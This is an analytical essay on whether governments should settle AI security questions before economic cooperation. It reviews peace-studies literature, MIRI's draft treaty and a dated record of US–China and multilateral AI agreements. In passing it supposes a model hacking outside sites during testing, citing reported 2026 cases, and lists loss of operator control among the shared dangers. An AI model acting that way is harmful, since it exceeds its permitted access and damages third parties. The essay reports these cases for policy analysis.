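The US government has applied security powers to AI models that companies sell to the public, although defence exemptions are supposed to leave civilian rules to civilian regulators. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

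Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. The Information reported that by early November the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

This secrecy seriously hinders harmonisation. Japanese officials, for example, can hardly recognise an American test if they don't know what it covers or what counts as a pass. A certificate from Tokyo or London also would not have kept Anthropic's models available in June. Allies that depend on American models now have to consider their own rules and the chance that Washington will intervene for reasons it does not publish.

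The power to withdraw a model quickly could still be valuable if the model proved dangerous. Allies could make that power part of a common regime by agreeing on the grounds for using it and how soon to notify one another. The American government would have to share some of its reasoning, at least in confidence.

Securitisation is the process by which political actors persuade others to treat an issue as a threat that justifies exceptional measures. *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation* argues that this has happened to technology rules that once dealt mainly with trade and consumer safety. AI is especially prone to securitisation because nearly every application could have some security use, so cautious officials may treat all of them as security matters. Agreements on shared standards and mutual recognition then become harder to maintain because governments want to keep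 the final decision for themselves.

China, the EU and the United States now all treat AI as a security issue, but they mean different things by it. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, mapped which terms appeared within about 15 words of one another in official texts from 2023 to 2025. In the EU's texts, "high risk" had the most connections, and safety was most closely associated with health. In American texts, safety was most closely associated with robustness and reliability. In Chinese texts, the central term was *anquan*, which means both safety and security, and it was most closely associated with social stability.

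Guo and Zhang conclude that the three regulate different things under the same name. Their evidence suggests that a shared declaration on "AI safety" may hide large disagreements. An American negotiator might take the term to mean that a model works as intended, and a Chinese negotiator that it does not produce politically disruptive content.

However, Guo and Zhang's conclusion goes further than their method allows. Words that appear close together do not show what officials do, and Chinese combines two ideas that English separates. They also describe the United States as taking a market-based approach that manages risk sector by sector. The American documents they studied include a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models was a very different policy, so these national styles may be less stable than the study implies.

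### What armed forces could gain from common rules

Defence ministries have reasons to support some limits. An army does not want a weapon that attacks its own soldiers or a planning system that invents facts. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, updated in 2023, requires realistic testing and "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Armed forces also want developers to protect model weights from foreign spies. Mueller notes that most measures to protect AI from attack give a country little offensive power, so a rival has little reason to fear them. Common security standards for laboratories could therefore suit both sides, provided neither had to describe its actual defences.

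Rivals also want to avoid an accidental war. In 1972, after several dangerous encounters between their ships and aircraft, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It set rules for signalling and keeping a safe distance, banned mock attacks on the other side's ships, and arranged regular meetings between naval officers, without limiting the size of either navy. Similar rules for autonomous ships and aircraft would regulate behaviour that the other side can see, which avoids most of the inspection problem. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons may eventually produce such rules, though governments have not decided whether the results will be binding.

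In their 2025 chapter, Vaynman and Volpe think leading states also share an interest in making military AI easier to distinguish from civilian AI, because visible weapons deter enemies and keep later limits possible. American and Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used similar technology, but by the 1970s they could be told apart because the missiles stood in hardened underground silos while space rockets still took off from surface launch pads. Armed forces could likewise run AI on separate hardware and networks, or add technical markers that civilian models lack.

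Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies set these standards together in an "AI cartel", which could put stricter conditions on outsiders. Companies might join for access to government contracts. But armies often want to hide new weapons, and a state that planned to cheat could leave the markers off. Excluded countries would probably resent the cartel for the same reason many resent the privileges of the nuclear powers.

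Securitisation can hinder or encourage international agreement. As *The securitization of the EU’s digital tech regulation* points out, governments that see a technology as a threat may try harder to reach an agreement because they fear an arms race. But their common interests will usually be narrow. Nuclear rivals, for example, want each other's early-warning systems to be reliable, since a false alarm could start a nuclear war, but they don't want to help each other aim missiles.

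Allies have more to share, and they could begin without removing any exemption. Their armed forces could build on civilian tests of frontier models, much as European defence ministries did with civil airworthiness rules, and add classified tests for military tasks.

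## What is the case for settling security questions first?

Armed forces will resist many limits on AI, and supporters of a security-first order doubt that years of economic cooperation would change their minds. They point to the urgency of the worst dangers and to some former enemies that made peace before they traded much. They expect rivals to agree more easily on a common danger than on how to divide profits. They also want to save economic benefits as a reward for accepting security limits.

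### Did peace come before trade?

France and Germany fought three wars between 1870 and 1945 and then became close partners. Norrin Ripsman's *Two Stages of Transition from a Region of War* (2005) explains this change in two stages. The governments first put their quarrel aside because of the Soviet threat and deep US involvement in Western Europe. Democracy and common institutions then kept the peace. Ripsman dates the end of the first stage to 1954, as Kulkova notes in *From Negative to Positive Peace in Western Balkans* (2019).

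Ripsman later wrote a book that also covers Israel's treaties with Egypt and Jordan. Lehigh University's *Promoting Peace* quotes his finding of no evidence that significant business pressure compelled France and Germany to make peace. He thinks outside governments waste money when they pay for exchanges between societies whose leaders have not yet agreed to end a conflict.

Charles Kupchan's *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010) finds a similar order in a wider range of cases, including Britain and the United States after 1895. In his account, a government that faces several threats makes a concession to one rival, and the rival responds in kind. Trade and personal contacts then grow. Companies that profit from better relations lobby to improve them further, as neofunctionalists would expect, but politicians have to make the first concession.

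These histories are evidence against the idea that trade alone will make enemies cooperate. However, they do not show that governments must settle security questions before they start cooperating on the economy. The six founders signed the coal and steel treaty in 1951, in the middle of Ripsman's first stage, and it used an economic institution to address a security problem.

A security settlement may also fail to produce economic cooperation. When Egypt and Israel made peace in the late 1970s, they agreed on 65 economic, social and cultural protocols. Ripsman reports that they have implemented none of them since Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, was assassinated. But they have not gone to war again. A security agreement on AI might similarly prevent a disaster without ever leading to common rules on trade or product testing.

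Kulkova tested Ripsman's theory on the Western Balkans. NATO's bombing and troops stopped the fighting there in the 1990s, but she attributes later cooperation mostly to the prospect of joining the EU. Her case supports settling security first, then using economic and political rewards to bring about much of the cooperation that follows. She also objects that Ripsman built his theory on Western Europe, a very unusual region.

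Research on the opposite order is also weak. In *Beyond Commercial Liberalism* (2009), Press-Barnathan noted that scholars had not rigorously tested whether cooperation spills over from economics to security. Statistical studies gave conflicting results even on whether countries that trade more fight less. Realists, who emphasise power and rivalry between states, think cooperation spreads from security to the economy, so trade may result from peace.

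The United States and China have neither a common enemy like the Soviet Union nor an outside protector. Supporters of settling security questions first hope that dangerous AI could serve as the common enemy. But the most dangerous systems would probably come from the two countries' own companies, so each government may fear its rival's AI more than AI in general.

### Why security promises are harder to keep

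Charles Lipson's *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs* (1984) uses game theory to explain why states cooperate more on trade than on arms. Trading partners deal with each other repeatedly, and one broken promise rarely ruins the victim, who can retaliate next time. This gives both sides a reason to keep their promises. In security, a state that cheats may do so much damage that the victim cannot respond.

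Suppose a government gains 5 points by cheating and then loses 1 point a year because others stop cooperating with it. If they would otherwise have cooperated for another ten years, the government loses 10 points and ends up worse off. But if cheating wins the contest outright, the government avoids those losses and keeps its 5 points.

A secret training run could be the second kind of cheating if it produced a decisive military advantage. Lipson's argument therefore suggests that an ambitious security agreement on AI is unlikely to succeed. Economic cooperation may not improve its chances, because ten years of trade would not make a decisive advantage any less tempting. Earlier warning of cheating would help more. Dividing the agreement into small steps, such as giving notice of large training runs, would also help more, because each side could survive if the other cheated on any one of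 them.

### How much would waiting have to help?

The argument from urgency is that slow economic integration may pay off too late. A simple model, for illustration only, makes the trade-off clearer.

Let *T* be the number of years in which a catastrophe could happen and rules could still prevent it. The risk is the same in each year, and successful security rules remove it. If governments try now, they succeed with probability *p*₀ and gain *p*₀ × *T* safe years on average. If they first spend *t* years on economic cooperation, they succeed with probability *p*₁ and gain *p*₁ × (*T* − *t*) safe years. Waiting is better only if

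*p*₁ / *p*₀ > *T* / (*T* − *t*).

If *T* is ten years, the economic phase lasts four and *p*₀ is 0.2, then *p*₁ must exceed 0.33, so economic cooperation would have to raise the chance of success by two-thirds. If *T* is only five years, *p*₁ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. These figures assume a small yearly risk. If the risk is 5% a year and the catastrophe can happen only once, the ten-year threshold for *p*₁ rises from 0.33 to 0.37.

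The model allows only one attempt at security rules and assumes that the economic phase does nothing for safety. The table shows how high *p*₁ must be under different assumptions, with *p*₀ still at 0.2 and the economic phase at four years.

| Assumption | *T* = 10 years | *T* = 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | Above 0.33 | Impossible |
| The risk starts at zero and grows steadily | Above 0.24 | Above 0.56 |
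| Security rules take two years to negotiate, whenever talks begin | Above 0.40 | Impossible |
| The economic phase cuts the risk by a quarter while it lasts | Above 0.17 | Above 0 |
| The economic phase raises the risk by a tenth while it lasts | Above 0.40 | Impossible |
| Governments can try again after four years, with the same chance as if they had waited | Waiting is never better | Waiting is never better |
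| Governments can try again, but the early failure halves their later chance | Above 0.56 | Impossible |

The results depend heavily on what happens during the economic phase. If a chip register and common product tests cut the risk by a quarter, even a five-year wait becomes attractive. If the phase mainly spreads advanced chips to more countries, it could raise the risk instead. Trying early leaves time for a second attempt, which is an advantage unless a failure does lasting damage to relations. Governments could also pursue both kinds of agreement at once, and would then have to choose only if officials' time or political goodwill ran short.

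Nobody has good estimates of *p*₀ or *p*₁, and *T* is very uncertain. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033, roughly one to seven years from the end of 2026. Automated research could speed up progress so much that slow negotiations would struggle to keep up, though it would not itself be a catastrophe.

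Waiting could also make security rules harder to enforce. Dangerous models would need less computation each year, chips would spread to more places, and governments might build secret data centres once they understood what was at stake. Economic cooperation would have to build enough trust to outweigh all this for *p*₁ to exceed *p*₀.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. They define superintelligence as AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement would stop its development, perhaps for decades, but let people keep using existing models.

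The United States and China would lead the agreement through a council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the council would apply these rules:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations. This is less than a tenth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4, which came out in 2023.
- Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations need approval and monitoring. Smaller runs need neither.
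- Owners must move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to a monitored site.
- States must restrict research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

The limits on research are the most controversial part of the agreement, but the rest would soon fail without them. If training kept getting about three times more efficient each year, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about a fifth of one chip after four years to give the same protection. MIRI's *Summary* describes an H100 as three to ten times as powerful as most consumer PCs, so by then inspectors would need to monitor ordinary computers.

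Members could respond to a violation with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyberattacks or military force against the site. That threat may be believable against a small country, but carrying it out against the United States or China could start a nuclear war. A member that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, but a government that had decided to race would be unlikely to comply.

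The draft has the same basic difficulty as the Baruch Plan, because each leading state must accept intrusive checks on a technology that it hopes will give it an advantage. Governments would also have to believe that the danger is serious enough to justify the sacrifice. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be enough, but they acknowledged in 2025, and again in the version published in July 2026, that the political will did not exist.

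They therefore outline smaller steps. The United States and China would begin by promising not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical infrastructure, and each would start tracking chips within its own borders. They would then open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on important systems and warn each other of major training runs. After that, the two countries would negotiate binding limits and jointly test verification methods. This order still puts security first, but its early stages require little more than sharing information and exercising restraint.

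### Would rivals agree sooner on a shared danger?

An agreement on dangers that would hurt every country should raise fewer worries about relative gains than a deal over profits would. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a Forbes article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), names four dangers that recur in national policies: cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control.

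Fear of biological weapons probably offers the best basis for agreement, since almost any country could be a victim of an engineered disease. Agreement on cyberattacks is harder, because the governments that fear them also carry them out. Governments disagree about what counts as manipulation, and the article itself calls loss of control the most debated of the four. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, announced in May 2026 that Washington and Beijing would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models from terrorists and other rogue actors. Because these groups are a common enemy, the protocol is closer to Ripsman's first stage than an agreement to restrain each other would be.

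The GCSP article recommends narrow instruments instead of a comprehensive treaty. States would test models for the four dangers before release and give special attention to those trained with more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations. The lower figure is a hundred times MIRI's limit, a gap equal to about four years of progress in training efficiency. Companies would have about 72 hours to report critical incidents, such as stolen weights, harmful autonomous cyberattacks or a significant loss of control. New York's AI safety law already sets a similar deadline.

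Incident reporting requires no foreign inspectors, and a direct incident channel between Washington and Beijing would need a common definition of an incident anyway. But reporting works only if companies and governments are honest, and it starts after something has gone wrong. The article also treats similar national laws as evidence of agreement, but two countries can both require reports from their companies without telling each other anything.

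Rivals have sometimes shared safety technology. Bucknall and colleagues describe how, in the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States benefited because an accidental Soviet launch could have destroyed American cities. The early devices were also simple enough to explain without revealing much about the weapons.

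Work on a common definition of an incident should be similarly safe, because it uses knowledge that both sides already have. Bucknall and colleagues also consider verification research suitable for rivals, but a partner could hide a flaw in a shared tool and use it later to fake compliance. Publishing the tool's code and paying outsiders to find flaws would reduce that risk.

Bucknall and colleagues also cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory with cameras of an agreed resolution. Russia and the United States both joined but have since left, so an arrangement that protects secrets can still break down when relations worsen. The study compares the risks of cooperation but does not measure its benefits, so the subjects that are safest to share may do little to prevent a catastrophe.

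A shared danger does not guarantee cooperation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments argued over where the disease came from and competed for vaccines, although they all had an interest in controlling it. An AI disaster could lead to similar quarrels if each side blamed the other's model.

### Would early economic concessions weaken a later bargain?

Suppose access to advanced chips would benefit a country by 10 units and admitting inspectors would harm it by 6. It will admit the inspectors if it can get the chips no other way. If the seller has already promised the chips without conditions, the country has no reason to admit the inspectors.

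The seller can still threaten to stop deliveries, but the threat is believable only if the seller values the inspections more than the lost sales, and its own companies will lobby against stopping. The argument for settling security first is strongest for concessions that nobody can take back, such as technical knowledge or a copy of a model's weights. It is weaker for chips, because buyers need new ones every few years, and weaker still for access to a model over the internet, which the owner can end at once.

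Economic ties can even create bargaining power, as the disputes over chips and minerals show, but that power can fade. Press-Barnathan cites Dale Copeland's argument that trade restrains a state only as long as it expects the trade to continue. A government that has suffered repeated export controls may conclude that it will lose access whatever it does, and so see little point in concessions.

The bargaining argument therefore supports attaching security conditions to economic benefits more than it supports leaving economic questions until later. In the talks between Egypt and Israel, President Jimmy Carter offered both countries military and economic aid as part of the peace settlement. The United States would have had less influence if it had given the aid years earlier without conditions, or if it had refused to discuss aid until after the peace.

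### Will governments act before a crisis?

Some doubt that governments will agree on serious rules in any order until something goes badly wrong. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British think tank Chatham House, argues that durable international rules rarely come from foresight alone. In its view, the United States has no reason to bind its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home, and China cannot accept outside access to its models' weights and training. A crisis could change both positions by making inaction more damaging.

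Wilkinson and colleagues give several examples of how crises have affected international rules. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 led to safety conventions that the Cold War had blocked. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and required banks to hold more capital. But the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017, which infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, produced few international rules, because no institution was responsible for them. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that a crisis is most likely to bring lasting change if it hurts all the major powers equally, has a clear cause, and falls in a field with trusted experts and an existing institution.

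In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that governments change their minds about AI faster than they can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as a technical law about consumer markets. When AI became politically important, national leaders took over and reopened compromises that officials had already made. Leicht expects the same to happen to any international body designed in advance. He predicts that states will make narrow deals in response to particular shocks, as they did with the naval treaty of 1922, which the powers signed once Britain could no longer afford the arms race.

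Both criticisms also apply to an economic-first order, since it relies on institutions that governments design years before they need them. They may apply to it more strongly, because leaders who meet after an AI disaster will want to deal with the danger that caused it. The sceptics are predicting something close to a security-first order that starts late.

The historical evidence is also less conclusive than Wilkinson and colleagues suggest. They chose three crises to study and did not compare them with agreements that states reached without a crisis, so their cases cannot show how rare such agreements are. In 1967, for example, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit before any country had stationed one there. But they gave up little, because missiles on the ground could do the same job.

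A more serious objection is that the first AI crisis may be too large to learn from. Scher and colleagues argue that governments have to stop AI development before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. If they act afterwards, they must also control how people use the model, which would require much more intrusive checks. MIRI answers the objection that political will is lacking by saying that it often appears suddenly, and that a near miss might be enough to create it.

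The sceptics themselves recommend preparation. Wilkinson and colleagues cite the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases. Negotiators had a draft ready years before governments agreed to it. Wilkinson and colleagues want similar drafts for AI, in separate parts that leaders can combine to suit the crisis. They would also give national AI safety institutes formal emergency powers beforehand. Leicht also wants short, practical proposals ready for leaders who may have only one night to decide. He warns that hurried agreements can be bad, as the Treaty of Versailles was, or short-lived, like the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

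Governments could draft a reporting deadline or a ban on certain cyberattacks now and adopt it when leaders wanted it. MIRI's proposed limits on training would require them to start tracking advanced chips well before they agreed on any limit, because inspectors would need to know where the world's chips were. Governments that began looking only after a disaster would have to trace chips through years of unrecorded sales.

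## In what order have governments reached agreement on AI so far?

Governments have been reaching agreements on AI since 2023, and the order of those agreements is some evidence about both schools. If economic interests come first, deals on trade and investment should precede agreements on dangerous uses and help to produce them. If shared dangers come first, agreements on dangerous uses should come earlier. Governments may instead begin with whatever requires the least of them, in any domain, as the OECD found in other fields of regulation.

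The table lists the main agreements. It includes trade deals between the US and China that are not about AI, because the economic-first theory depends on them, but it leaves out ordinary trade agreements among allies.

| Date | Agreement | Domain | Parties | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Code of conduct for AI developers | Testing, security and reporting | G7 | Voluntary | Companies' own reports, since 2025 |
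| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Dangers of frontier AI | 28 states and the EU, with the US and China | Political statement | None |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministers' statement | Testing and severe risks | 27 states and the EU, without China | Political statement | None |
| September 2024 | Council of Europe convention | Human rights | European and other states | Binding on states that ratify it | National reports to the other parties |
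| November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement | Nuclear decisions | US, China | Political statement | None |
| November 2024 | Network of AI safety institutes | Model testing | Nine states and the EU, without China | Voluntary | Members compare test results |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Access, sustainability and trust | About 60 states, with China but without the US and Britain | Political statement | None |
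| August 2025 | UN scientific panel and dialogue | Civilian AI | UN members | Sets up both bodies, with no duty to regulate | None |
| October 2025 | Busan truce | Trade, export controls and minerals | US, China | Temporary suspensions | Each side can see whether goods move |
| December 2025 | Pax Silica | Supply chains for compute | US and allies | Political statement | None published |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Access, growth and trust | More than 80 states, with the US and China | Voluntary | None |
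| May 2026 | Boards of Trade and Investment | Trade and investment | US, China | Political commitment | Regular meetings |
| September 2026 | Tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods each way | Trade | US, China | Each government changes its own tariffs | Traders see the duty they pay |
| September 2026 | AI dialogue and incident channel | Testing and incident reporting | US, China | Political commitment | None |
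| September 2026 | Military crisis communications | Military | US, China | Promise to sign a memorandum | None published |
| November 2026 | Paris Call | Test results and report formats | Governments and companies | Voluntary | Public repository |
| 19 November 2026 | Shenzhen understanding | Military decisions | US, China | Unwritten | None |
| 21 November 2026 | Geneva decision | Autonomous weapons | 128 parties to a UN weapons convention | Mandate for more talks | None |

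Only one of the eighteen, the Council of Europe's convention, is a treaty, and it is mainly about human rights. None of the eighteen allows outsiders to inspect a developer or an army.

### Trade talks and AI talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, and the meeting went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander recall in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) that Washington sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, so the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi nevertheless affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries therefore began by agreeing on one of the most sensitive military subjects, almost a year before the Busan truce on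 trade.

The next agreements came in May 2026, when President Trump went to Beijing. He and Xi agreed to set up a Board of Trade for non-sensitive goods and a Board of Investment. They also agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Chinese and US officials held the first session that September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This is the best evidence in the record for the economic-first school, because the officials used tariff talks to discuss the risks of AI as well.

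A security scare, not trade, created the demand for the dialogue, though the trade talks gave officials a convenient place to meet. MacCarthy and Schonander date the turning point to 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release it publicly.

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* lists the main results: a channel for AI incidents, a further AI dialogue in November, a memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries, progress on the tariff cuts, and a two-month extension of the trade truce. The presidents settled these at one meeting, so the dates don't establish whether agreement on trade led to agreement on AI or the reverse. Trump also told reporters, "When you're leading, you don't open it up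 to each other," and said that the United States would not slow its own AI work.

### Farm goods and chips

The tariff arrangement is the most concrete of the September results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) describes it as better tariff treatment for $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction. Most of the cuts are for goods such as farm products and holiday decorations. The United States sold China about $144 billion of goods in 2024 and bought about $439 billion, so the arrangement could cover roughly a fifth of US goods exports to China and 7% of Chinese goods exports to the United States.

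The Board of Trade first met by video on 13 November. Its agriculture group met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November to discuss farm trade, market access and the regulation of farm products, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026). George Chen, a consultant quoted in Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026), thought farm trade was easier to advance than AI and chips, and that early results there could build trust. Farm trade still took six months to move from the agreement in Beijing to a first working meeting, and the Chinese ministry announced no common rule afterwards.

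In the same weeks, the United States moved away from agreement on compute. It announced its latest chip controls on 16 November, and they took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Any goodwill from farm trade had no visible effect on the controls.

There was little reason to expect functional spillover here, because selling more soybeans does not depend on an agreement about chips. The two governments had also limited the Board of Trade to non-sensitive goods, so its remit never covered chips.

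### Two promises about human control

On 20 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had reached an understanding in Shenzhen about military AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of it, one that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that "no major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

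The difference is large. If a general approved an attack on an air base and drones then chose their own targets there, the attack would satisfy the second version but break the first. A Czech report, Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, raises the question of whether approval of the whole operation is enough or a commander must confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained this or how anyone would monitor compliance.

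According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks includes the understanding. China's summary of the meeting called for keeping AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. Trump and Xi also signed a declaration with President Putin that day. The declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), repeats that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promises a dialogue on nuclear risks, without setting a date. It does not mention AI, although it would have been an obvious place to repeat the 2024 promise about nuclear decisions.

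The two sides gave up little by making either promise about human control. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that in 2024 each side already wanted humans in charge of its nuclear weapons for its own reasons, and that the two negotiated only when and in what context to announce it. The same is probably true of the 2026 understanding, since few generals want a machine to start a major operation by itself.

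A human can also be involved without deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make.

The two militaries have cooperated more practically on avoiding accidents at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that officers met from 18 to 20 November and reviewed how well both sides had followed their rules for encounters between ships and aircraft that year. Each navy can see what the other's ships do without inspecting them.

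These talks are held under a 1998 agreement, so they do not depend on the new trade boards, but they do depend on political relations. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two sides resumed them only after Biden and Xi met in November 2023.

### What have the AI dialogue and the G20 produced?

Before the September talks, Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results for the two governments to aim at:

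- a channel for urgent warnings;
- a shared definition of a "genuine security threat" from frontier AI;
- a regular working group on slowing AI development if necessary;
- a joint commitment to publish research on controlling AI;
- a joint statement by the presidents about loss of control.

By early December the two governments had agreed on the first of the five but had not publicly delivered any of the other four in full. The five are a demanding standard, because an American think tank set them and neither government had promised to meet them.

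The governments' aims were more modest. On 10 November Bessent said he expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The White House had promised a further exchange by November. The presidents discussed AI in Shenzhen, but neither government has published testing methods or results from a separate meeting of experts.

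Even the incident channel is unfinished. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to tell the other. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general.) Suppose an American model hacked other organisations' sites during a test, as in the cases OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026. If the victims were all American, it is unclear whether Washington would have to warn Beijing. A channel also fails if one side does not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

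A shared definition would settle part of this, but China linked it to a wider complaint. In a September commentary, its state broadcaster called for a clear line between real security threats and technological competition, and for Washington to show that any rules would bind American companies. Bessent ruled out a pause, saying China would not join one.

The G20 summit in Miami is on 14 and 15 December, so it has produced nothing yet. AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports Trump saying that Xi will attend. The summit's main themes are deregulation, energy security and new technologies, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026). At a meeting of G20 ministers in September, the United States presented "Carolina Principles" that would reserve new regulation for new kinds of problem. Trump has since declared that the United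 States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The summit is therefore unlikely to produce a binding safety rule, though Trump and Xi could add detail to the incident channel.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Wider groups have reached agreement in nearly the reverse of the order the economic-first school expects. Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to discuss the most serious dangers. The United States and China both signed its declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Seoul summit in May 2024, ministers promised to work on thresholds for severe risks, but China did not sign their statement. France hosted the February 2025 summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs and access to AI. India gave these topics still more attention when it hosted in February 2026.

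The number of signatories rose from 28 states to more than 80 as the subject became less threatening, although the United States and Britain refused to sign in Paris. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. Both countries later signed the voluntary declaration in New Delhi. Each host chose its own guests and agenda, so the change of subject reflects the hosts' priorities as well as what other states were willing to accept.

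The G7 began even earlier, with a code of conduct for developers in October 2023. Since 2025, companies have published their own reports on how they follow it, but no outside body audits them.

The network of AI safety institutes, which started in November 2024 without China, does more technical work. Its members have tested models together and compared their methods. Most of them were allies that already had an institute or were building one, which gave them an unusual advantage. In December 2025 the network took a new name that mentions measurement and evaluation but not safety.

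The UN General Assembly adopted an American-led resolution on AI in March 2024 and a Chinese-led one that July, both without a vote. Neither required any state to change its laws. The scientific panel and the global dialogue followed in August 2025. China has also launched a World AI Cooperation Organization, which the Center for American Progress regards as China's response to Pax Silica. If each power builds up its own group, states may harmonise rules within two blocs and make agreement between the blocs harder.

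### The Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons are the clearest case of governments taking up a security question without waiting for economic cooperation. States had discussed them for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

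About 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026). A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other states to start negotiating a rulebook also failed. The UN secretary-general had hoped for a binding agreement by the end of 2026.

The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a text. If each independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance of agreement would be about 28% (0.99¹²⁸). In practice, governments influence one another and the objections came from a few powerful ones, but the consensus rule still explains much of why the result was weak.

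The American position in Geneva also helps to show how little the United States gave up in the Shenzhen understanding. It could endorse human involvement in major operations on 19 November and oppose binding rules on autonomous weapons two days later, because the understanding did not mention particular weapons and nobody could enforce it.

### How well do the three predictions fit?

The dates do not support the prediction that economic agreements come first well. The statement on nuclear decisions came before the trade truce and the boards, and the AI summits shifted their focus from catastrophic risks towards growth. Still, holding the AI dialogue within the trade talks suggests that economic contacts can help. Pax Silica also expanded from supply chains to regulation, although the resulting declaration favoured light rules. So far, no economic agreement in the table has led to a binding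 safety rule.

The dates fit the **security-first** school better, since Bletchley and the nuclear statement are among the earliest agreements. But the school also expects a shared danger to produce serious commitments, and there is little sign of them. Between 2024 and 2026 the promise of human control widened from nuclear weapons to major military operations, but the earlier promise was a written statement and the later one was a remark in a television interview. In Schmitter's terms, this is closer to muddle-about than to spillover.

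The prediction that governments agree first on whatever demands least of them fits best, with one correction. They started with the least demanding promises in many domains at once, including sensitive ones such as nuclear weapons, rather than with the least sensitive domains. Washington and Beijing gave up almost nothing by stating that humans should make nuclear decisions, whereas inspections to prove it would have required them to give up a great deal. In trade, they cut tariffs on holiday decorations but left chips out.

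The third prediction is hard to disprove, because one can call almost any agreement easy once governments have signed it. A difficult agreement reached before the easier ones would count against it. The Council of Europe's convention comes closest, because it was binding and early, but it exempts national defence and lets each state choose how to apply it to private companies.

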